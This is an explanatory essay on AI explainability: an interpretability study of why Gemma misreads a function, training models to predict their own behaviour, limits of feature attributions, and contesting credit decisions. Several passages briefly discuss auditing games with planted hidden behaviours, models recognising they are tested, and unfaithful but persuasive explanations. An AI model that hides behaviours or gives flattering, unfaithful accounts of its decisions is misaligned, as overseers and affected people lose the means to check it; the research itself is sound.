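One investigation concerned an error by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user asked it to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the rest of the program unchanged, Gemma made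 the error in only 1 of 30.

The names "upper" and "lower" also led to the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The error occurred because Gemma relied on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic. Someone who read only Gemma's confident description of the function would have had no reason to suspect the names.

The researchers treat such explanations as useful summaries that may be incomplete or partly wrong. They base their tests only on the measured results of the edits, which they turn into claims such as "renaming the inputs would change the rate of this error by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The gap between these limits means fewer claims are mislabeled by chance, since a rate measured on 30 answers can easily be off by 10 points.

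They also removed claims whose cause was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not recur when an agent repeated the edit. For Gemma, this filtering and balancing the true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The main findings were the same without the filters.

A complete investigation cost about $1.90, not including running the model under study. A lender could use the same approach to find out why its model recommends refusing certain applicants, because the lender can edit their files and rerun the model.

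### Three tools that did not improve predictions

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders. An AI predictor saw the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In one condition it had none of these tools, and in the others it could use one of them up to five times.

The table shows the results for Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

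| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two significantly lowered Gemini's. The researchers tried allowing more tool calls, showing more of the activations, and having another AI model work overnight to improve each tool's instructions, but none of these changes helped. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for a model that wrote out its reasoning.

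The predictors did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on claims where the edit had no effect, and fell from 73% to 63% on claims where it did have one.

In one case, accurate-sounding descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activations referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would not change Gemma's choice. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

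The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Less direct clues were more common, but added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation. A description saying that a model's activations represent "Twitch streamers" does not explain why the model chose one streamer over another.

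### Why the tools did better in auditing games

Planted behaviours are probably easier to detect. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces of the planted behaviour in its activations even when the prompt is unrelated. In a game where a model has to keep a word secret, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active but absent from the conversation. The cause of Gemma's programming error was visible in the prompt, so there was no such concept to find, and it was hard to tell which of many ordinary details mattered.

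The two tests also differ in that an auditor in a game has to come up with an explanation, whereas a CHIVE predictor has to judge one it is given. A tool could be good at suggesting ideas but poor at choosing between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend natural-language autoencoders partly for suggesting ideas. In one of their cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions helped them find faulty training data.

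*Would this change your answer?* challenges this defence. The researchers described four behaviours from the earlier paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five possible explanations. For every behaviour, the published explanation was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This suggests that the tool was not needed to think of those explanations. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have influenced the details they included. Finding the right idea early can also save an investigator time, even if a language model could have guessed it.

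Karvonen and colleagues are careful about how far their result extends:

- The test covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal. For causes that nobody can check this way, such as a model's unwritten recognition that it is in a test, the poor results are a warning but not direct evidence.
- All three tools read activations. Tools that examine a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or that trace connections between its parts might do better.
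- The predictors could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result therefore does not cover the methods that switch parts off or swap them.
- Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

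The results of the same experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on about 37,000 and 40,000 claims, respectively, about their own behaviour, using the measured results as the correct answers. None of the training targeted the hint test, so it showed whether the skill carried over to a new setting. The accuracies below are calculated from the published rates of correct and mistaken "yes" answers.

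| Model and cue | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cues | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cues | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training helped in every case, but the larger model still missed 89% of the user opinions that had changed its answer. Both models also improved on new claims from ordinary conversations and from simulated safety tests, where they came close to Opus.

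The trained models do not seem to have gained any special insight into themselves. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about each other as well as about themselves, using the same amount of data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. Training apparently taught them how such models tend to behave, which another model can learn too. Earlier studies that used hints had conflicting results on whether models have special insight into themselves, and the researchers suggest that it might emerge with more data.

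Training models to write full explanations worked less well. After this training, the larger model correctly attributed its answer to a hint 68% of the time, up from 59%, but the smaller one did not improve. On new investigations, the explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they described the effects of edits confidently but often wrongly. A lender that trained its model to explain refusals this way might get more specific letters that are no more accurate.

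### Complete explanations of mechanisms

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now prioritises research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving easier. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it runs in production on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

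The CHIVE results are relevant to only part of this plan. A monitor can be useful if it detects a worrying concept in a model's activations, even if nobody knows why the concept appeared. But Lindsey also wants interpretability to help investigate which factors in a situation led a model to misbehave, which is close to the question that all three tools failed to help answer. Investigators should therefore test a suggested cause by editing the prompt or the activations whenever they can.

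Some researchers think the field is giving up on complete explanations too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models are understandable without a sparse autoencoder. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the units examined had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study also from the company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as predictable and easy to summarise.

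Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if the percentages are right, a list of what each neuron does does not yet explain a particular answer, just as a list of the words in Gemma's prompt does not show that the names "max" and "min" caused its error. Trying neuron descriptions on CHIVE's claims would test whether the descriptions help people identify such causes.

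## What explanations cannot show

Suppose a lender's explanations pass every test described so far, in that they are faithful and stable, and loan officers make better decisions with them. A refused applicant may still be unable to tell from an explanation how a particular change would affect the score, what the explanation leaves out, or whether the refusal was a mistake. Researchers have proved some of these limits mathematically, while others are supported by experiments or by philosophical arguments about what makes a decision wrong.

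### Questions that attributions cannot answer reliably

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that, for many kinds of model, inferring the effect of a small change in a feature from its attribution can be no better than guessing. For example, an applicant who sees a large attribution for debt will probably assume, on this weak basis, that slightly less debt would lower the score.

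Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for a reference group. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

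Three invented models illustrate the problem. Each has a single feature, the share of income an applicant spends on debt. The applicant spends 50%, and the reference applicant spends 0%. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the score for 50% minus the score for 0%.

| Model | Score at 0% | Score at 40% | Score at 45% | Score at 50% | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
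| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 |

Cutting debt from 50% to 45% lowers the score in model A and raises it in model B, but debt has the same attribution in both. Models A and C give identical scores for debt between 40% and 50%, but their attributions differ. A positive attribution therefore does not show that reducing a feature would lower the score, and an attribution of 0 does not show that the model ignores the feature.

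The proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it further away to give the attribution any chosen value. It assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value, with some of the reference data lying outside the range in question. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to allow such changes, as neural networks usually are. The toy credit model, with its three yes/no features, is too simple for the theorem to apply.

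Suppose someone uses only the attributions to decide whether the score rises or falls with debt near this applicant. Let p be the lowest chance of a right answer among all models whose score rises there, and q the lowest chance among those whose score falls. By the theorem, p + q ≤ 1. Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with p = q = 0.5.

Because p and q describe the worst cases, the theorem does not show that attributions usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined more typical cases. For one family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time.

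They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks but not others, and every method was close to guessing on images. These results are empirical, so a lender's own model could behave differently.

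Some cases escape the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The most useful escape is to run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the chance of detecting that a feature matters:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

Here δ is the size of the change to the feature, ε is the smallest effect on the output that matters, L is the maximum rate at which the output can change, and n is the number of altered inputs, chosen at random. If L is 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting that a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01. For ten features changed together, a 90% chance requires roughly 20,000 runs. A lender can often run the model that many times, but an applicant who receives only a letter cannot run it.

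### When an explanation says nothing about other cases

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of result to counterfactual explanations and anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "high debt and a short credit history", and the model gives the same decision to most people who meet it. In the paper, an explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other people that the model's output alone does not.

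Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the reader already knows about the model. SHAP values, ordinary counterfactual explanations and anchors with exceptions are all uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, but they become informative if the reader knows that the tree has a limited depth. For unlimited trees, any finite number of these explanations is still uninformative.

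Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or higher, and truthfully tells a refused applicant that spending 38% of income on debt would have led to a score of 0.44. The applicant cuts this share to 37% and reapplies. The explanation doesn't rule out another refusal, because the model could approve people at 38% and refuse them at 37%. But if the lender also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.02 per percentage point, the applicant can be sure of approval anywhere between 35% and 41%, as long as nothing else changes.

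A counterfactual explanation is informative for any of these models if the lender can guarantee that it describes the nearest case with a different decision, because everyone closer to the applicant must then get the same decision. An anchor without exceptions is informative for a similar reason. In practice, programs search for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

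The theorem concerns what a reader can conclude with certainty. An applicant might reasonably think such sharp jumps are unlikely, but Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future work. Their positive results also use a weak standard, since an explanation can count as informative while ruling out very little. They accept that uninformative explanations can help with exploring data or debugging, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

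### What a short explanation leaves out

An explanation that covers everything a model does may be too long for anyone to understand. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a version of this in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They show that if a task is complex and a model performs well on it, no explanation of the model can be both short and completely faithful.

Their measure of complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question. Suppose an explanation is completely faithful, so that a program can use it to calculate the probability the model gives to every possible answer. The program then needs only a short code to pick out the right one. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024, for example, needs a code of about 10 bits. The explanation and the code together produce the right answer, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest program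 that does so. Leaving out some small terms:

length of explanation + length of code ≥ complexity of the right answer

A better model gives the right answer a higher probability, which shortens the code for that answer. A complex answer therefore needs a long explanation.

The theorem is limited because its inequality cannot require an explanation much longer than the answer. A program can always produce an answer by copying it out, so an answer's complexity is never much greater than its length. For a yes/no loan decision, the inequality requires almost nothing. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate this complexity in practice, so the claim that real tasks are complex enough remains a hypothesis.

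A lender's model with twenty yes/no features can receive 1,048,576 different kinds of applicant. If its decisions followed no pattern, an exact explanation would have to list the decision for each kind. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation of a random function that is much simpler than the function itself must contain substantial errors, while a simple function has a perfect explanation that is just as simple. Real credit models lie somewhere between these extremes, so a lender cannot use the theorem to work out how much its explanations leave out. Tests of how well people predict the model's outputs can give some indication.

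Large language models are a clearer case. The program and weights of an open model are a complete explanation of it, and anyone can download them. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A model with a billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, takes up 16 billion bits in a common format, or about four years of reading. A repetitive explanation might be easy to follow despite its length, but then someone could write a shorter version.

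Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Deciding which parts matter is a value judgement, and a company may judge differently from the people it makes decisions about. Alice's lender, for example, mentioned her income and work history but not her gender. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that people should be able to challenge a decision with a counterfactual about race or gender even if it is not the smallest change that would alter the decision, because there may be no sensible way to define the smallest change.

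### Why a true explanation does not make a decision right

A faithful explanation describes the model, including any flaws, but whether an applicant should have been refused also depends on the facts about that applicant.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should, by a lender's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. The lender wants to refuse only people who would not repay. Because it cannot know in advance who they are, it sets a limit on the risk it will accept and estimates each applicant's risk from the features in the file. The table shows four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

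| Level | What the applicant can argue | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | "I would have repaid the loan" | Facts that the lender overlooked |
| Epistemic contestability | "My true features do not justify a refusal under your own risk limit" | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | "You would decide wrongly about someone like me" | A counterfactual explanation or an anchor, combined with a correct intuition |
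| Somewhere inaccuracy | "Your model misestimates the risk of someone like me" | LIME, combined with a correct intuition |

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanations can support the two lower levels, and use counterexamples to show that these explanations do not establish the higher ones. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who spends 50% of income on debt, and says it would have approved the same person at 49%. The applicant may object that two people this similar should get the same decision. If that is true, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the wrong one could be the approval.

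LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances of approval, when most people would expect the opposite. If most people are right and LIME's simple model fits the lender's model closely enough, the lender's model must misestimate the risk for some similar application. But the error could be at a different loan amount, or too small to change any decision.

An anchor leads to a similar result. Suppose the model refuses 95% of the nearby cases that meet the anchor's conditions. If more than 5% of all nearby cases meet those conditions and also have a sufficient reason for approval, the model must wrongly refuse at least one of them. But an applicant who can prove they have such a reason already has grounds for a reversal, so the anchor adds nothing to their case.

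All three arguments assume that the intuition is correct, but it may not be. A lender can reasonably treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult. A very high income can come with irregular self-employment and a greater risk of default.

The final step, from these theorems to the conclusion that the lender need not reverse its decision, rests on the philosophical assumption that a reversal requires evidence about the decision itself. This is reasonable because nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, so if errors elsewhere were enough, almost anyone could demand a reversal. But an error in a similar case may still be a good reason to review the decision.

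### Evidence that can justify a reversal

A lender that retrains its model with a different random seed, or another equally reasonable setting, may get one that is about as accurate but decides some cases differently. Suppose it trains 20 such models, and 12 refuse a particular applicant while 8 approve. Either 12 or 8 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision the applicant's features justify, so a model chosen at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

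This calculation assumes that the data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it uses. Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to sample the models at random, without considering the applicant, which would also prevent it from choosing models that happen to agree. The models are likely to disagree when their scores are all close to the limit or spread far on both sides of it.

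A 40% chance of error is a strong reason to review the refusal, but it does not show that the refusal was wrong. The lender still has to decide how much disagreement justifies reversing it. Even if all 20 models agree, the decision may be wrong, because they may have learned the same error from the same records.

Equally good models can also differ in their reasons for a decision. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when such models rely differently on correlated features. If one model relies more on debt and another more on missed payments, a faithful ranking puts debt first for one and missed payments first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The lender can avoid the contradiction by reporting the two features as tied, but the ranking is then incomplete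 because it no longer orders every pair.

Errors in the data can give a person clearer grounds for having a decision reversed. If correcting a false entry for high debt would turn a refusal into an approval, the lender can hardly reject this evidence without questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and run the model on a limited number of corrected or alternative inputs.

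Sometimes the file is accurate but leaves out something important. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes that the detection model never received. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also prove that the best possible decisions with additional evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than those without it.

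Such evidence is difficult to use because the lender has no model of how drafts, notes or an unusual family situation affect the risk. The applicant has to make the case to a person, and the two may have to negotiate. Some mistakes cannot be detected at the time. For example, no available evidence could show that an applicant with very poor prospects will win the lottery and repay the loan.

### Whether explanations help people challenge decisions

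These arguments qualify the earlier, more optimistic view of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that counterfactual explanations could help people contest automated decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues object that the paper does not show when a challenge based on such an explanation should succeed.

Huang and Grote reach a more moderate conclusion, partly because they require less evidence. They count a decision as contestable if the person has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision. They also begin with discrimination, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside. An explanation such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an ..." may be enough to justify a challenge, whatever it shows about the accuracy of the prediction.

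However, the applicant has to receive the right counterfactual. A model might reject a woman who is not white but accept her if both her race and her gender were different, but not if only one were. Checking every combination of ten yes/no characteristics would take 1,023 counterfactuals.

The value of an explanation also depends on what else the person knows. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled jobs after a personality test. A counterfactual showing that a better test result would have led to an interview was not enough. Behm also had to show that the result reflected his bipolar disorder and that the disorder did not affect his work, for which he had reports from earlier jobs. Another applicant with the same result and explanation might have no such reports.

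Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find simple errors in the data. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. She would discover the mistake if the bank happened to tell her which ratio would have led to approval, because her true ratio is already lower. The bank could more easily show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

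They propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them on the model, with help from case workers who know the law and the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access. The two papers therefore disagree more about which decisions to call contestable than about what applicants need.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has accepted that a counterfactual may be a suitable explanation, but sending one may not be all a lender has to do. The GDPR also gives people the right to contest a decision and to check whether their data are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues say these rights arguably extend to testing alternative inputs and learning how much equally good models disagree, and they argue that post-hoc explanations alone are not an adequate effort to comply.

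### The costs of explaining

Explanations can help people game a model. An applicant who learns that the toy model counts recorded debt could borrow from a relative to pay off a bank loan just before applying. The score would fall from 0.8 to 0.1, although the applicant would owe as much as before. Huang and Grote warn that people with more money and better connections can do this more easily, so explanations could increase inequality. Paying off the loan from savings would also lower the score, but it would reduce what the applicant owes, which a lender should want to encourage.

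Letting people test their own inputs can also reveal the model or private information about others. Eight queries are enough to learn every score the toy model can give. Larger models take more queries, but competitors could pool the answers they receive. Methods for protecting privacy work only if the lender limits the number of queries, which makes it harder for applicants to find the evidence they need. Companies cannot avoid this conflict by calling everything a trade secret, because the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out national laws that generally deny access on that ground.

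Providing the additional evidence also costs money, because the lender has to train and check several models, respond to new facts and perhaps pay for case workers. Critics object that this holds algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest decisions means little without the evidence to use it, and that a company that cannot provide that evidence perhaps should not automate the decision. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable, but note that relying only on independent safety checks would leave individuals with less control over decisions about them.

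Explanations can also create false confidence, even when they are true. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who reads SHAP values as a guide to what would happen to a patient if treatment changed a feature. The values describe how the model's output for this patient differs from an average. They do not establish what the model would predict after treatment, let alone what would happen to the patient, and clearer wording or a better chart cannot supply that information. A lender can reduce the risk by running the model on nearby cases and stating in the letter which changes it has checked and the results, such as "clearing only your debt would not lead to approval".

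## Having affected people judge explanations

In the tests described so far, evaluators decide what an explanation has to achieve, and applicants at most take part in an experiment. Applicants could also decide which questions a refusal letter should answer, which failures matter most, and whether the letters are good enough to send. Interviews before development can identify what people need, but not whether the finished letters meet those needs.

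### The arguments for participation

One argument is that affected people know which questions they need answered. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, including job-seekers, retired people, job counsellors and care workers. Each had to decide whether to support adopting either an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' employment prospects or a health-monitoring wristband for elderly people. They could question a researcher freely for 15 minutes, then for another 15 minutes with a list of questions from earlier research.

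Participants asked 158 questions about the systems' purpose, consequences and practical use, and an account of how the model works would answer few of them. People who saw high risks wanted to know why an organisation would introduce the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. Most questions about the data, and many about the model, came only after participants had seen the list, and before then nobody asked how reliable the predictions were. Eight people asked about data privacy and misuse, but only two questions in the whole study concerned ways to misuse the system itself. Affected people can therefore raise questions that developers miss, but they also overlook some important ones. An evaluator should collect affected people's own questions first and then show them a list.

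Other members of the public are a poor substitute for the people affected. *Automatically disadvantaged* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes surveys in which more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK chose between waiting for a human to make a welfare decision and getting a faster one from an AI system that wrongly rejected more people. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept the AI system. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The surveys did not ask about explanations, but people who have never had trouble getting credit could similarly misjudge refused applicants.

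Another argument is that lenders morally owe the people they refuse reasons they can assess and dispute, because a refusal can make someone lose a home or a business. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* adds a practical argument for people who care only about good outcomes. When someone challenges a decision, explanations help the organisation make the right changes to its decision process.

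If applicants have to be able to assess the reasons for a decision, the lender needs to involve applicants in testing whether they can. But the lender owes reasons to each applicant separately. A panel of applicants cannot accept a poor explanation on someone else's behalf, so its approval does not replace the individual's right to contest a decision.

The remaining argument is that organisations have an interest in giving explanations that flatter them. *Project explAIn Interim report*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes discussions in which people from industry made similar points. Some said people tend to give explanations that make themselves look good and do not accurately describe how they decided. Others thought some organisations blame technical difficulty for their lack of explanations when the real obstacle is cost.

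This is a good reason to have someone independent judge the explanations, but an auditor could do that too. Affected people might not notice a flattering explanation, because they cannot tell from a letter whether it is true. But they can stop the lender from choosing all the questions. Alice's lender mentioned her income and work history but not her gender. A panel of affected people could insist that testers also check whether the lender would have accepted a man with the same finances.

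### The citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry

In early 2019, two citizens' juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who spend several days hearing evidence and discussing a policy question before reaching a conclusion. The ICO and a patient-safety research centre commissioned the juries. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results.

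The organisers advertised for jurors and received 451 applications. They chose 18 people in each city to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to reflect the range of views on automation in a national survey. Each juror received £500 for five days, plus £25 for expenses. An independent panel of three checked the materials for bias.

Jurors spent the first two days learning about AI and the law, and heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations. On the next two days they considered four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. In each scenario they chose between three systems. System A was 75% accurate and explained its decisions fully. System B was 85% accurate and showed which factors mattered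 but not how. System C was 95% accurate and gave no explanation.

| Scenario | Voted for A | Voted for B | Voted for C | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% | 28% |
| Kidney transplant | 3% | 6% | 92% | 36% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% | 67% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% | 72% |

In the stroke scenario, jurors wanted a fast and correct diagnosis and thought explanations could come later. In the kidney scenario, they cared about avoiding failed transplants and wasted organs. One group compared a match to winning the lottery, where the winner does not need to know the order in which the balls came up. Some jurors also thought an explanation would help little because patients could not change the medical facts behind the decision.

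Jurors placed less weight on accuracy in recruitment because they doubted there was a single best person for a job. They wanted rejected candidates to get feedback that would help them improve. In the criminal justice scenario, they thought explanations would help offenders change their behaviour and help people detect and challenge bias. Many also doubted that AI could judge something as complex as whether a person will reoffend. Jurors who preferred System C mentioned the lower risk to the public, and some thought it could remove the biases of individual officers.

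The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B while the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems. When both juries answered general questions on the final day, no juror thought that AI systems should explain their decisions in every context, and only one wanted explanations where a human would not normally give them. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should set different rules for different fields instead of a universal right to an explanation.

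### How the question shaped the votes

The organisers built the trade-off into the question by choosing accuracy figures to give jurors clear choices, not to describe real systems. The votes are therefore not evidence that accurate systems have to be unexplained. The ICO acknowledges that some experts consider the choice a false dichotomy, and that the materials arguably overstated the accuracy of some systems and left out their robustness, which may have made System C more attractive. McGrath (2021) argues in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* that the juries might have reached different conclusions with additional measures and other forms of explanation.

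The wording may also have led jurors to imagine that the system would be right about them. Some industry representatives asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had pictured receiving a wrong diagnosis. One juror wrote that an explanation matters only when a case goes wrong and someone investigates, but people most need explanations in those cases.

The accuracy figures also describe decisions before anyone challenges them. Out of 100 people, System A makes the wrong decision for 25 and System C for 5. If explanations helped 20 of those 25 people get their decisions corrected, and nobody could correct System C's errors, the two systems would end up equally accurate. That is a high rate of correction, and a correction would come too late for a stroke patient. Such a rate is more plausible for job applications, where there may be time to appeal.

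Differences in who spoke to the jurors also weaken the comparison between health care and the other fields. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients. In the other scenarios, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from job applicants or offenders.

The jurors' reasons are therefore more useful than the percentages. The jurors valued explanations in cases where people could change something, challenge the decision or uncover bias. All of these apply to credit, although neither jury considered a credit scenario. The juries also did not judge any actual explanations, so their findings do not show how well affected people would judge them.

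### What lay assessors can do

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, February 2026) comes closer. It asked 18 people without AI training to decide what would make a credit model fair. The simple model classified applicants as good or bad credit risks with 76% accuracy.

In sessions of about 95 minutes, researchers explained the applicants' features, how the model worked and how much weight it gave each feature. Participants first described fairness in their own words. They then saw cards explaining eight existing measures of fairness, and used a prototype tool to turn their ideas into rules a computer could check. When the tool could not express an idea, the researchers helped formulate it and wrote the code during the session.

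The participants produced 47 criteria. Only 15 applied a single existing measure, and 13 of these concerned features that the researchers did not class as legally protected. For example, one participant required the model to classify unskilled workers with good credit correctly as often as other workers with good credit. Another 8 criteria combined existing measures, and 6 used new ones. Three of those 6 used the share of creditworthy people whom the model wrongly classifies as bad risks. Experts already use this measure, but the researchers had not shown it to the participants.

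The remaining 18 criteria concerned how the model reaches its decisions. Ten banned certain features, such as gender or whether the applicant has a telephone. The others set limits on a feature's influence, for example by requiring credit history to count for more than anything else.

Participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a short test of fairness concepts afterwards. With teaching and technical help, lay people can evidently state precise requirements that differ from those experts would choose. But a lender could obey a precise ban on using gender and still discriminate through a closely related feature, so technical testers should tell a panel what each of its criteria would fail to detect. The study is limited as evidence about explanations because participants judged a model simple enough to explain directly and did not have to decide whether a letter described it truthfully. The researchers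 also recruited them through a university, and their average age was 31.

### Answering to both the model and the person

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that explanations should meet two standards, together called double accountability. An explanation has model-fit if people can use it to understand and check how the system reached its decision. It has world-fit if it connects the decision to evidence that people can recognise and assess for themselves.

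For the toy applicant with all three problems, the explanation "max(D, M) = 1" has good model-fit but means nothing to most applicants. The false letter that gives a short credit history as the reason has poor model-fit, though it sounds sensible. "You have €9,000 of debt and missed two payments, and either would have led to a refusal" could meet both standards. The applicant can check the debt and missed payments against bank statements, and a tester can run the model to check that either would have led to a refusal.

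The paper's experiment shows why both standards are necessary. Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. They then had ChatGPT classify reviews and explain its answers using the kinds of clues those people had mentioned, such as exaggerated praise. In a second study, 166 people compared these explanations with words that an earlier method had highlighted as important. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the written explanations, the averages were 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness.

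The researchers did not measure whether the written explanations were faithful. They instructed ChatGPT to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" rather than to reproduce the reasoning behind the classification. The highlighted words also came from a different classifier, so participants were not comparing two explanations of the same model. Their strong preference shows that people like explanations that resemble their own reasoning, and a false explanation can resemble it as well as a true one.

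Naveed and colleagues recognise this risk. They recommend testing both whether explanations are consistent with the model and whether people can see why the evidence supports a decision, and contest the decision when the evidence does not support it. Their own study relied on participants' ratings and written comments, so the value of combining these tests has yet to be shown.

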